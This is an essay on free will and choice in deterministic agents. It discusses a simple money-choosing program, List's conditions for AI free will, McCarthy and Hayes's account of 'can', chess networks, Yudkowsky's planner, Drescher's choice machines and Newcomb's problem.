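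A variant of the money program illustrates this. Two ten-dollar bills lie on the table, one on the left and one on the right. The program ranks its options only by how much money they yield, so the two bills tie. It breaks the tie with an internal clock that repeatedly counts seconds from 0 to 3, taking the left bill on even seconds and the right bill on odd ones.

| Clock reading | What the program wants and believes | Bill it takes |
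|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wants money, believes there are two tens | Left |
| 1 | Wants money, believes there are two tens | Right |
| 2 | Wants money, believes there are two tens | Left |
| 3 | Wants money, believes there are two tens | Right |

Let $f(s)$ be the bill that the program takes when the clock reads $s$, and let $M=\{0,1,2,3\}$ be the set of readings that go with the agent-level state in the middle column. Given a reading of 2, the only possible action is $f(2)=\text{left}$. Given only the agent-level state, the possible actions are

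$$\{f(s) : s \in M\} = \{\text{left}, \text{right}\}.$$

At the level of wants and beliefs, the program could take either bill, although the clock settles which one it takes.

If the left-hand bill is a five instead, there is no tie to break, so the program takes the ten at every clock reading, and the set of possible actions shrinks to one. The argument from levels therefore gives the program an alternative only when it has no preference between the bills. We could make taking the five possible again by leaving the program's preference out of the agent-level state, so that a program that preferred small bills would count as being in the same state. But the preference explains why the program takes the ten, so a description without it would explain the choice poorly.

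List has another argument, which avoids this difficulty. To explain an action as a choice, he says, we assume that the agent had several options, evaluated them against its goals, and chose one on that basis. Economists who explain what shoppers buy assume that the shoppers could have bought something else. List always chooses a non-alcoholic drink at restaurants, as his friends can predict, and he sees no reason to deny that he faces a choice each time. On this argument, taking the five is open to the program because we mention that option when we explain why the program took the ten. The argument fits the money program much better, but it doesn't depend on the micro-states, and a compatibilist could accept it without appealing to levels.

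### Artificial agents

List uses this account to ask whether AI systems can have free will. He proposes a checklist of three conditions, and a system that meets all of them has free will in the sense he is interested in:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** there are different courses of action that it could take.
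- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The third condition also involves counterfactuals. When List raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention makes the difference, because he would not have raised it without the intention and would have raised it with the same intention in other similar circumstances. The exact state of his neurons is too specific to make the difference, because he would still have raised his arm if a few of them had fired differently. For an AI system, we ask whether its beliefs and goals ever explain its actions better than its low-level operations do.

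List checks the conditions using Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. Dennett held that anything we can usefully predict this way is an agent by definition. List treats success at prediction and explanation only as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He does not claim that any current system has free will, and he allows that free will may come in degrees.

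One objection is that large language models contradict themselves when the prompt changes, so they may have no stable beliefs to act on. List responds by citing Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text and that whether a model has beliefs is largely an empirical question. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably track places and dates. This is decent evidence that the models represent the world but much weaker evidence that they want anything, and List's first condition requires both. Other critics point out that many AI systems act only when a person prompts them. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year, which seems a fair reply.

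The most awkward objection for List concerns simple programs. A chess computer considers the legal moves, scores each one and plays the best, so it seems to meet his conditions for free will. List does not want to attribute free will to it. He replies that we can explain the computer equally well as a mechanism that goes from one board position to the next by a fixed rule, and that we should attribute free will only to systems that are clearly better explained as choosing agents. But he admits in a footnote that it may be impossible to state the fixed rule without mentioning the scores. If so, the mechanical explanation still contains the comparison of moves it was supposed to replace.

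List's standard also depends partly on what people can manage to explain. He suggests that an AI system might qualify if it is so complex that explaining it without beliefs and goals is practically infeasible. If engineers later built a tool that made the mechanical explanation easy, the system would fail the standard, although nothing inside it had changed. Because List holds that capacities are real and don't depend on the observer, he would have to say that the system had never had free will and that the earlier evidence was misleading. That position is consistent, but it means that any present verdict on a complicated system could easily be overturned. The money program would fail already, because it is simpler than a chess computer.

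Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, define free will much more strictly, as the ability to violate physics, which no deterministic machine in a deterministic world can have. Yet they define the exercise of free will as choosing between two or more options, which a machine can do. In their chess example, the machine's processors suggest different moves, and the machine recognises that it has a choice and asks itself "If I do this, then what?" until it settles on a move. List and the Blums disagree much more about what to call this process than about what the machine does. Neither account includes a method for answering "then what?" about a move that the machine will not make.

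### What the other bill would have been worth

Similar cases can sometimes supply the answer. Suppose program A castled in 200 of its thousand games and won more often after castling than after playing a move it had rated equally. That is good evidence about what castling is worth, because A used the pseudo-random number to choose between the moves, and the number had no other effect on A's chances of winning.

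The money program has no such record for the five-dollar bill, because it takes the ten every time it sees this offer. The version with two tens sometimes takes each bill, so its records are a good guide to whether it could take the right-hand one, but they can mislead it about what it would get. Suppose a shopkeeper adds a dollar to the right-hand bill on odd seconds and removes it on even ones. The program takes the right-hand bill only on odd seconds, so its records show ten dollars for the left-hand bill and eleven for the right. When the clock reads 2, the program will take the left-hand bill. If it relies on its records, it will calculate that the right-hand bill would have brought in an extra dollar, which is wrong because there is no extra dollar on an even second.

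Taylor and Dennett count the "would" claim "if you had tripped Arthur, he would have fallen" as true if Arthur falls in every world in $X$ in which you trip him. As a loose guideline, $X$ should include worlds where you trip him and worlds where you don't, and worlds where he falls and worlds where he doesn't, but these should otherwise be very similar to the actual world. They use this guideline to deal with a puzzle from the philosopher Kit Fine. If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war, yet a world in which a faulty wire prevents the war seems more like ours than one in which the war happens. Under the guideline, $X$ must include worlds with a war, and we should avoid adding broken wires for convenience.

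It helps less with how Nixon came to press the button, which is the difficult part in the program's case. In one world very like ours, the clock reads 3, and the program takes the right-hand bill and gets eleven dollars. In another, the clock reads 2, a hardware fault makes the machine take the right-hand bill, and it gets ten. If $X$ contains both worlds, it is false that the program would have got eleven dollars and false that it would have got ten. If $X$ contains only one of them, the answer depends on which one we left out.

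A person who knew about the shopkeeper would immediately say ten dollars, imagining the clock still at 2 and only the bill changed. But the program always takes the left-hand bill when the clock reads 2, so a statement about what would follow if it took the other bill is a counterpossible, and we can't determine whether it is true by considering a similar world.

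## How a planning program lists its options

The money program can return only the answer it does return, but the gripper that picks up the bill will respond to whatever signal it receives. The computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969) based a definition of "can" on this kind of difference in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. People often decide what to do by evaluating the results of the different things they can do, and McCarthy and Hayes thought an intelligent program would have to do the same. It would therefore need an exact sense of "can" that gives it several alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine".

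### Cutting the wires

McCarthy and Hayes model the world as a system of connected automata. An automaton is a device whose next state depends only on its present state and the signals it receives. The signals it sends depend on its present state. If no signals come from outside the system, the starting states of the automata determine everything that follows.

To find out what a box $p$ can do, we disconnect the wires leading out of it and imagine sending signals down them ourselves. We call the original system $S$ and the altered one $S_p$. Then $\text{can}(p, \pi, s)$, "box $p$ can bring about condition $\pi$ in situation $s$", is true if some sequence of signals on the cut wires eventually takes $S_p$ from $s$ to a state in which $\pi$ holds, whether or not $p$ would have sent those signals.

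The example has three boxes, which all start in state 0. Box 2 keeps a running total, adding the signal from box 1 and twice the signal from box 3 at each step. Box 1 sends a 2 while it is in state 0, leaves that state after one step, and sends a 1 from then on. Box 3 stays in state 0 forever and sends only zeros.

| Time | Signal from box 1 | Signal from box 3 | Total in box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
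| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The total jumps from 0 to 2 and never falls, so box 2 will never be in state 1. But if we cut the wire from box 1 and send a 1 at time 0, box 2 is in state 1 at the next step. Box 1 can therefore put box 2 in state 1. Box 3 cannot, because box 1 adds 2 at the first step whatever we send down box 3's wire. McCarthy (2000) returned to this example and said that box 1 can put box 2 in state 1 but won't.

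The same operation works on the money program. If we cut the wire between the program and the gripper and send "five", the machine ends up with five dollars. The operation also gives the right answer about the shopkeeper who adds a dollar to the right-hand bill on odd seconds. If we leave the clock at 2, cut the wire and send "right", the gripper picks up a bill with no extra dollar. We suppose only that the gripper received "right" from somewhere else, not that the program returned "right" when its clock read 2, which is impossible.

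McCarthy and Hayes also used cuts to interpret counterfactuals. They treated "If I had struck this match yesterday, it would have lit" as a question about a system in which the nerves are cut where they leave the speaker's head and the signals for striking a match are fed in at the cut. Whether the match lights then depends on conditions such as whether it is wet. They thought a program would need statements like this to learn from its mistakes. Unlike Moore's conditional, Dennett's similar worlds and List's levels, their method provides a way to work out what an action would lead to, but it requires knowing how the parts of the system are connected.

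### Where to cut

Once we cut the wires from box 1, its internal rules make no difference to the rest of the system, so any other box in the same position would have the same abilities. On this definition, what something can do depends on its place in the system and not on its internal program. The definition suits political freedom rather well. As McCarthy remarks, East Germany denied its citizens choices, though not the kind of free will that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics.

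The definition needs more detail if signals also arrive from outside the system. Suppose a ten-dollar bill is under one of two cups, a light shows which, and the machine may lift only one cup. No fixed signal to the gripper gets the money in both cases. The machine therefore cannot get the money if "can" requires one sequence of signals that works whatever comes in. It can if the signals may depend on what comes in, because some program in its position could use the light to choose the cup, even if the installed program ignores it. McCarthy and Hayes defined both versions and did not know which was preferable.

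It seems odd that a person's abilities should depend on position and not on the person. McCarthy and Hayes reply that we can make the cut inside the person:

- If we cut at the joints, anyone can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would do it.
- If we cut where nerve impulses reach the muscles, weak muscles rule out the jump, but anyone can ride a unicycle.
- If we cut where an imaginary "organ of will" sends its decisions to the rest of the brain, most people cannot dial the President's private number, because they don't know it.

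Even the last cut doesn't explain the sentence "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". If we kept narrowing the meaning of "can" until people could do only what they actually do, the word would be useless. McCarthy and Hayes conclude that "can" has no single best meaning.

This helps with the money program whose filter deletes every five. If we cut the wire to the gripper and send in a different command, the machine can take the five. If we instead cut the connection from the settings file and send in different preferences, it cannot, because the filter still deletes that option. The same two cuts distinguish what Lehrer's candy-hater can pick up from what he can choose.

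McCarthy and Hayes recommend cutting at the output when a machine is deciding what to do. The machine has not yet computed what it will do, so they think it appropriate for the machine to consider itself able to do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

McCarthy and Hayes also admit that the answers depend on how we divide the world into boxes. A Martian looking at a roomful of people might treat all the heads as one box and all the bodies as another. A second Martian, who sees separate people, can point out that each head interacts much more with its own body than with other heads, and will continue to do so after the meeting ends. McCarthy and Hayes add that very few systems divide into two parts with only a few signals passing between them, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if a system did so in two very different ways. They conclude that our usual division into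 people and things is almost certainly the preferred one.

This is a good reply to the Martian, but it doesn't settle every case. Suppose two identical money programs run in different rooms. A cut at one gripper leaves the other program's output unchanged, although the two programs always give the same answer. We might doubt that the cut gives the right result here, although the rooms are clearly separate boxes.

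### Simple deterministic free will

Nobody could describe a person as an automaton in practice. McCarthy and Hayes suggested that it might take $2^{10^{10}}$ states to represent what someone knows. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, used a coarser description called situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. A situation is the state of the world at one moment, and $\text{Result}(a, s)$ is the situation that follows if action $a$ happens in situation $s$. Since $\text{Result}$ covers every available action and doesn't specify which one happens, it describes a future with branches. McCarthy adds two sentences that select a branch:

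$$\text{Occurs}(\text{Does}(actor, \text{Choose}(actor, a_1, a_2, s)), s)$$

$$\text{Choose}(actor, a_1, a_2, s) = \begin{cases} a_1 & \text{if } \text{Prefers}(actor, \text{Result}(a_1, s), \text{Result}(a_2, s)) \\ a_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In words, the actor does the action it chooses, and it chooses $a_1$ if it prefers the result of $a_1$ to the result of $a_2$. Otherwise it chooses $a_2$. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who can choose between an action that leaves him with two million dollars and one that leaves him with one million. He prefers more money, so it follows that he will take the two million.

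The actor first works out the available actions and their results, then chooses the action whose result it likes best and does it. Both stages are deterministic, even though the theory used in the first has branches. McCarthy calls this simple deterministic free will, and offers the term "imitation free will" to anyone whose philosophy rules out calling it real. An actor can have it without knowing that it has choices or deserving praise or blame for them. It also doesn't require much complexity, a point on which McCarthy disagrees with Dennett. Greedy John is about as simple as such a system gets, and the money program is no more complicated.

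McCarthy's earlier paper also gave formulas for "I can, but I won't". If an action is possible in a situation, the agent can bring about its result. The agent will not do that action if it can bring about something better. The money program could use these rules to prove both "I can take the five" and "I will not take the five". The two statements don't conflict, because the "can" statement comes from a list of possible actions, not from a forecast of what the program will do.

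An agent can also have an option that it doesn't know about, or know that it has one without knowing how to use it. McCarthy says he might know from the newspaper's chess column that he could give checkmate in three moves, but not yet know how.

### Frogs, apes and chess programs

McCarthy thought that chess programs have simple deterministic free will, because they compare the consequences of their moves, and that almost no animals have it. He supposed that a frog that sees a fly just flicks out its tongue, without comparing a future in which it catches the fly with one in which it doesn't. By this standard, a person exercises free will when deciding whether to push through some bushes after weighing the danger to their eyes, but not when blinking to protect an eye.

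McCarthy called his view of frogs a prejudice and described evidence that would change his mind. Suppose part of a frog's brain responds differently to the tastes of different flies, and responds in the same way, but weakly, when the frog only sees one. If a frog looking at two flies imagined each taste in turn and then chose consistently between them, McCarthy would concede that it had free will in his sense.

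McCarthy proposed testing apes with a lever that pushes a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize bounces off six baffles, each with two settings, and ends up with the ape or with a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus. There are 64 combinations of settings, so an ape could learn the right response to each by trial and error. But if it trained on 32 and then got the other 32 right without further practice, we could reasonably conclude that it was predicting the bounces. Dennett told McCarthy that some experiments suggested apes do sometimes consider the consequences of alternative actions.

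McCarthy uses tic-tac-toe to show that a program's behaviour alone doesn't determine whether it has free will in his sense. An ordinary tic-tac-toe program considers its possible moves. The game has so few positions that somebody could instead store the right reply to each in a table, and a program that looked up its moves there would play exactly the same game. The lookup program would not have free will, because it never considers an alternative. Ken Thompson had written lookup programs for chess endgames with five or fewer pieces.

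List is unwilling to attribute free will to a chess computer, because we can explain the computer equally well as a mechanism. McCarthy attributes free will to it because of what happens inside it, and a better explanation from outside wouldn't change that. McCarthy's test is easier to apply to the money program, since anyone can read the code and see whether the program compares results.

McCarthy's notion of simple deterministic free will is harder to apply to a neural network. He conjectured that any successful chess program must have at least this kind of free will, and he noted that all the full-game programs of his day looked ahead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks that reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess without any explicit search. They were trained on about 15 billion move values calculated by Stockfish,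 a conventional chess engine. A network that scores every legal move compares alternatives, but it might do so by recognising patterns, because Stockfish had already looked ahead when it calculated the training values.

Researchers have since studied the internals of another chess network, from Leela Chess Zero, which also plays very well without search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though only weakly at that distance. It also considers more than one line of play. When Cruz interfered with the squares that mattered to one line, the network often switched to the other.

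*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports largely separate internal pathways for different candidate moves. In one position, White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture that doesn't end the game. Lin and colleagues traced this to the network giving too much weight to defence. The checkmate was among the network's candidate moves, but the network undervalued it.

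McCarthy was wrong if he meant that a program must explicitly search through moves to play strong chess. But the evidence from Leela supports him if he meant that a strong player must somehow take account of where different moves lead.

### Marking places as reachable

Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* uses an even simpler kind of program to explain why people think they could do things they won't do. A planner starts with a description of its current state, a goal and a set of actions. In forward chaining, it works outwards from the current state and labels each state "reachable" once it has found a sequence of actions that leads there.

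Suppose a planner in San Jose has to get to Berkeley. Its map shows roads from San Jose to San Francisco, from San Jose to Santa Cruz, and from San Francisco to Berkeley. The map also shows Honolulu, which has no road to any of them. The planner does this:

1. Label San Jose reachable, because that is the starting point.
2. Follow each road out of San Jose on the map. Label San Francisco and Santa Cruz reachable, and record the road to each.
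3. Follow the roads out of those two cities. Label Berkeley reachable.
4. Berkeley is the goal, so return the recorded route through San Francisco.

The planner never gives Honolulu the label but does give it to Santa Cruz, which keeps it even though this planner, with this map, was always going to return the route through San Francisco. Yudkowsky thinks human brains use similar labels, and that having one on Santa Cruz feels like being able to go there any time you want.

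The planner has to treat its actions as reachable before it begins searching. It can derive "I can break the window" from "I can throw a rock" and "the rock would break the window", but it doesn't derive "I can throw a rock" from anything further. If it had to establish that it would actually drive to Santa Cruz before labelling that road as reachable, it would need the result of the search to start it.

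Planners also rule out what can't be done. If every domino covers one grey square and one yellow square, dominoes can't exactly cover a board with unequal numbers of each. That covering is impossible whatever anyone chooses, whereas the drive to Santa Cruz fails to happen only because the planner chooses something else. Yudkowsky suggests that people who hear that the world is deterministic take it to mean that all actions except one are impossible in the same way as the covering.

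This is how Yudkowsky can accept both "I could jump off the cliff" and "it is physically impossible that I will jump off the cliff". Jumping is reachable because it is one of his basic actions, but his brain is such that it will never select that action. He prefers to say "I could, if I wanted", which repeats the conditional analysis, but the planner example also shows why anyone would need the concept of "could". "I could have a heart attack at any time" uses "could" in another sense, meaning only that there is some chance of it.

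### Objections from readers

Several commenters replied that Yudkowsky had explained the feeling of possibility but not possibility itself. One said that someone who knew celestial mechanics could still insist that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted to", which means only that Mars would be somewhere else if it were different. The comparison doesn't fit the planner, because Mars doesn't select its position by comparing it with others.

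Joseph Knecht, another reader, asked how "if I wanted" differs from "if 1 = 2" when determinism makes the wanting impossible. He was told that the only difference is that anyone can see at once that 1 is not 2, but you don't know which decision is determined until you have made it. The supposition is still impossible on this answer, which explains only why the agent hasn't noticed.

Knecht also complained that the explanation was circular, because "reachable" just means "possible to reach". Yudkowsky invited him to call the label "fizzbin" instead. The program labels its actions fizzbin, then labels their reliable consequences fizzbin, and returns a fizzbin route to the goal. No step uses the idea of possibility. Knecht replied that the program still divides states by whether it is possible to label them, but another reader pointed out that the program is deterministic, so each state either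 gets the label or doesn't.

Knecht's objection of circularity fails, but Yudkowsky conceded in his reply that the labelling does need "surgery on causal graphs". The program must have a model in which it can set one variable to a chosen value and compute what value another would then take. So he can define "could" without using "possible", but his definition still depends on "would".

Another objection is that an efficient planner skips most of its options, just as nobody deciding how to get home considers jumping off a cliff. If "could" depended on what the planner had actually labelled, a slow program that checked everything would have more options than a fast one that didn't. It seems better to say that both programs could take the skipped actions, even though only the slow one checked them.

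A label can also be wrong, just as people regularly hurt themselves trying to do things they thought they could do. Its correctness must depend on something outside the planner. Under McCarthy and Hayes's definition, a "reachable" label is correct if sending the planned signals down the cut wires would lead to that state. The label is then the planner's estimate of what it can do, and the readers were right that labeling a state "reachable" doesn't make it reachable.

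### The figure next to each option

Anna Salamon, another writer on AI alignment, calls a program a "could/would/should agent" if it lists alternative actions, assigns each an expected payoff and takes the action with the highest payoff. The listed actions are what the agent "could" do, and the payoffs are what "would" follow. Neither has to be sensible, so a program still qualifies if it lists taking a twenty-dollar bill that isn't there or values the five-dollar bill at a thousand dollars.

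Salamon says one reason to build a program that compares options, rather than a lookup table that could behave in the same way, is that computing power is limited. A designer with unlimited computing power could work out the best response to every situation in advance and store it. A real designer of a chess program cannot do this, but the program can concentrate on the positions that actually arise. Salamon adds that this reasoning assumes only the program's behaviour matters. If the heat from its computing affected the world as much as its actions did, a program that compared options might be a bad design.

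This explains why comparing options is useful, but not how to calculate the payoffs. Salamon recognises that the "if" clause is still impossible for every action the agent won't take. The money program therefore needs an interpretation of "if I take the five" that it can combine with the rest of its information without inferring that the laws of physics would break down. Salamon went on to compare three places in a causal diagram where the change could go. McCarthy and Hayes's cut at the output is an early version of one of them.

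A planner's list explains how "take the five" becomes an option for a program that will take the ten. The gripper has a command for it, and the search has to begin with the commands. But the planner takes the consequences of each command from its map, just as greedy John takes his two fortunes from $\text{Result}$. The road to Santa Cruz is on the map because somebody drew it, and the map doesn't include the planner. A complete map of a deterministic world would include the planner's code and show only the journey the planner actually makes, so someone would still have to draw the other roads.

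## Drescher's account of mechanical choice

In his book *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher built a theory of choice on claims about what would happen if an agent took a particular action. A planner's map, for example, shows what would happen if the planner drove along each road. Drescher then used the theory to argue that a person deciding whether to raise a hand has a choice about the state of the universe a billion years ago.

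### Machines with rules and machines with predictions

Drescher contrasts situation-action machines with choice machines. A situation-action machine has rules such as "in situation X, do A". A passage on ArtsJournal compares it to someone who keeps a list in their wallet and consults and follows it whenever an important decision comes up, without knowing why. A choice machine predicts what would happen if it took each action, assigns a value to each result, and picks an action based on those values.

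A situation-action machine and a choice machine can behave identically as long as nothing changes. But if the owner of a situation-action machine starts collecting small bills, someone has to rewrite its rules one by one. The money program is a choice machine, so it needs only one change to its preferences.

According to Drescher's definition, which Clark quotes in a 2006 review of *Good and Real*, an agent chooses by examining claims about what would be the case if it took this or that action, and then selecting an action by its preferences. Only the choice machine meets this definition, because a situation-action machine never examines a claim about an action it doesn't take. As with McCarthy's test for free will, a programmer could check whether a machine meets the definition by reading its code.

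Dennett's *Freedom Evolves* uses the same distinction. Reason's review of the book classes amoebas, birds and most other animals as situation-action machines, but also says that every animal gets to choose. Under Drescher's stricter definition, an amoeba that swims away from a toxin by a fixed chemical response makes no choice, even if swimming away is sensible.

### Fruit on one side, a cliff on the other

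Drescher (2009), in the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, describes a virtual world run by a computer program. The program specifies how the world starts and how to calculate everything that happens next, so the world has only one possible history. An agent in this world has some fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It likes fruit and dislikes falling, so it moves right.

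Drescher argues that an agent really chooses even if its program has already determined the outcome. Denying this, he says, would be like denying that a computer really adds up a list of numbers because the numbers already determine the total. In the book he makes the same point about a motor, which really does exert force in a deterministic world. Adding, spinning and choosing are processes, and a process can take place even if its result is already determined.

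Drescher's comparison with addition is a good reply to anyone who thinks the agent made no choice. It is a weaker reply to van Inwagen or Fischer, who never doubted that people in a deterministic world would deliberate. They worry about whether more than one future is open. A calculator can add two and two correctly without any possibility of getting five, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent could have gone left. Drescher's definition of choice doesn't require him to show this, since it mentions only what would happen after each action.

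Drescher also argues that an outcome can be unalterable without making effort futile. A fatalist in the virtual world, who thinks there is no point in doing anything in particular, misses the fruit. An agent that moves at random sometimes falls off the cliff. An agent that compares the two sides does better than either, so anyone designing agents to achieve goals would design them to choose, and natural selection would favour the same design. The agent's prediction about the cliff is useful even though the agent never moves left, because the prediction is the reason it doesn't.

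### A misplaced "impossible"

A commenter on the published transcript of the talk accuses Drescher of a mistake in logic. Let $E$ be the earlier state of the world, $L$ the laws of nature and $A$ the agent's action, and let the box mean "necessarily". If determinism is true, then

$$\Box\big((E \land L) \rightarrow A\big),$$

which says that $E$ and $L$ cannot both hold without $A$. It doesn't follow that

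$$\Box A,$$

which says that the agent's action could not have been different. To get from the first to the second, we would also need to know that $E$ and $L$ are themselves necessary. The commenter concludes that the agent's move to the right is not unalterable, because it depends on the agent's choice, but adds that Drescher's main argument survives.

The point about logic is correct, and van Inwagen's premises about the past and the laws are meant to fill the same gap. But Drescher probably doesn't make the mistake. When he calls events unalterable, he means that they "just sit, statically, in spacetime" and never change from one thing into another. That is equally true of an undetermined coin toss, so it implies nothing about necessity.

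However, the commenter's distinction does not work for every claim about a program. The money program's code necessarily returns "ten" on its input, regardless of $E$ and $L$, just as a list of numbers necessarily has a particular total.

### A choice about the distant past

Drescher next asks whether we can have a choice about something we don't cause. His argument goes like this:

1. The universe is deterministic, so only one history can follow from its total state at any moment.
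2. Say that a state of the universe has property $P$ if the laws lead from it to Drescher's right hand being up exactly a billion years later.
3. If Drescher raises his hand now, the state of the universe a billion years ago had $P$. If he keeps it down, that state did not have $P$.
4. Drescher has a choice about whether to raise his hand.
5. So he has a choice about whether the state a billion years ago had $P$.

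If Drescher wants, on a whim, the ancient state to have had $P$, he need only raise his hand. He says that a "would be if" relation, which *Good and Real* calls a subjunctive means-end relation, connects his action to the past state, and that he has exactly as much choice about one as about the other. He doesn't claim to change the past or cause anything in it. Neither the action nor the past state can change from what it is, so someone who accepts that he has a choice about raising his hand can't object that the past is unalterable. Clark admired the book but reported that the argument had not become intuitive on a first reading. *Can you control the past?* defends a similar conclusion and calls it "wild and disorienting".

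Drescher is right that unalterability is no reason to treat the two differently, but premise 3 leaves room for another reason. Determinism guarantees that a raised hand and $P$ occur together in every history that obeys the laws. It doesn't guarantee that if he *had* raised his hand, the past would have had $P$, because we might imagine that a law was broken instead. Suppose Drescher keeps his hand down. On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, if he had raised it, the distant past would have been the same, without $P$, and a small miracle in his brain would have broken a law. Drescher mentions Lewis's theory in the talk and says that it may not be the right version of "would be if" for making choices.

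In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) uses two bets adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed to show why this matters. Let $D$ be the claim that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and suppose your evidence favours it. Let $H$ be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with those laws, entails that you raise your hand now. $H$ is much like Drescher's claim about the past, but with a more recent date.

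- In the first bet, you care only about being right. You raise your hand to say that $D$ is true, or keep it down to say that $D$ is false.
- In the second bet, you get a large prize if $H$ is true, and a small bonus for keeping your hand down.

It seems obvious that you should raise your hand in the first bet. In the second, nothing you do can cause $H$ to be true, so it seems you should keep your hand down and collect the bonus. Elga proves that no theory can recommend both choices if it values each action by supposing you take it and averaging over what would then be likely. Most well-known decision theories work this way.

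Write $\Pr_{up}$ for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and $\Pr_{down}$ for your probabilities on the supposition that you don't. The obvious answer to the first bet requires $\Pr_{up}(D)$ to be greater than $\Pr_{down}(\text{not } D)$. Keeping your hand down in the second bet, however large the prize, requires $\Pr_{up}(H)$ to be no greater than $\Pr_{down}(H)$. But if your hand is up and $D$ is true, $H$ must be true as well. And if your hand is down and $H$ is true, $D$ must be false. Putting these together gives

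$$\Pr\nolimits_{up}(D) \le \Pr\nolimits_{up}(H) \le \Pr\nolimits_{down}(H) \le \Pr\nolimits_{down}(\text{not } D) < \Pr\nolimits_{up}(D),$$

so a number would have to be smaller than itself.

Drescher would presumably raise his hand in both bets, keeping the laws fixed and letting the past vary. Elga lists this as a possible solution, and Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, says that Cian Dorr makes a strong case that the past of a deterministic world depends on the present in this way. Elga also considers theories that hold different things fixed in different bets, and the reply that these aren't genuine decisions, but he doesn't choose between these options. Drescher's conclusion about the past is therefore easier to defend than it first appears, because rejecting it means giving up something else that seems obvious.

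### Two boxes

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969, makes a payoff depend on a fact of this kind. A small transparent box contains a thousand dollars, and a large opaque box contains either a million dollars or nothing. You may take the large box alone or take both.

In Drescher's version, a benefactor took a very detailed snapshot of the surroundings a few minutes ago and used it to simulate what you would do. The benefactor put the million in the large box if the simulated you took that box alone, and otherwise left it empty. Whatever you do now, the contents will not change.

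| | Million in the large box | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more whether the large box is full or empty. But if the simulation is accurate, people who take only the large box nearly always get a million dollars, and people who take both nearly always get a thousand.

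Drescher takes only the large box, for the same reason that he raises his hand to give the past property $P$. If you take only that box, the world at the time of the snapshot was in a state that leads you to do so, so the simulation predicted this and the million is in the box. The argument requires both a deterministic world and an accurate simulation, and Drescher admits that such accuracy is physically implausible for people. Simulating a deterministic program accurately is easy, because the benefactor can run a copy on the same input.

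People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem often say that it is rigged to punish rationality, like an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. Drescher finds this suspicious because, unlike the student, you know about the rigging and can allow for it. A student who knew about the marking would write wrong answers. But the student's marks depend causally on what they write, whereas the large box was full or empty before you started thinking. The comparison won't persuade anyone who thinks a choice should be judged only by what it causes.

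Drescher also describes a version in which both boxes are transparent. This creates a difficulty for the predictor, because what you do may depend on what you see, and what you see depends on the prediction. Drescher solves this by having the predictor simulate what you would do if you saw a million dollars in the large box. The million is really there only if the simulated you leaves the thousand behind. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, complains that transparent versions are not entirely coherent, because someone might take both boxes when the large one is full and only one when it is empty, and then no prediction could be right. Drescher's predictor avoids this problem because it predicts only what people would do on seeing the million. It leaves the large box empty for such a person, and the prediction is still correct if they then take only one box, because it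 was not about what they would do on seeing an empty box.

Drescher says that you should leave the thousand even if you see the million. He argues that if you were to take both boxes, the simulation would have shown it and the million would not be there, even though you can see that it is. He adds that people who disagree with him never see the million. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) agree with Drescher but report that the most common view is that the rational decision is to take both boxes.

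Drescher's advice is harder to accept when the boxes are transparent than when the large box is opaque. If the large box is opaque, you can suppose that you take both boxes and that the large one is empty without contradicting anything you have observed. When the boxes are transparent, evaluating that choice requires you to suppose that the large box is empty even though you can see the million in it. People who follow the advice get richer, which shows that it is good to be such a person before the simulation runs. It is less clear that this gives someone who can already see the million a reason to leave the thousand.

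### Correlation, causation or something in between

Drescher argues that if I have a choice about my action, I also have a choice about whatever would be the case if I took it. A 2009 review of his book *Good and Real* on the blog Bayesian Investor objects that this "would be if" relation behaves much like causation, and that if it isn't causation, there is no reason to treat it as more than correlation. The reviewer prefers to call it causation and says that choosing one box causes the money to be there.

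Correlation alone is certainly not enough. A sponsor gives a bonus to machines with a built-in preference for small bills. Machines that take the five get this bonus, but the money program could not earn it by taking the five.

Suppose the sponsor instead runs a copy of each program and pays the bonus if the copy takes the five. Any reasoning that leads the money program to take the five to get the bonus will lead the copy to take the five too, and the program will get $105. The records of past machines could look the same under both sponsors, so a program that knew only those records could not tell whether it could earn the bonus by taking the five.

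Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to make a similar distinction. Two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, will both answer 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. They say that the two answers, unlike the two colours, "subjunctively depend" on the same calculation. This gives the reviewer a relation that falls between correlation and causation. But to use it, an agent must suppose that a calculation has a result other than its actual one, which is a counterpossible.

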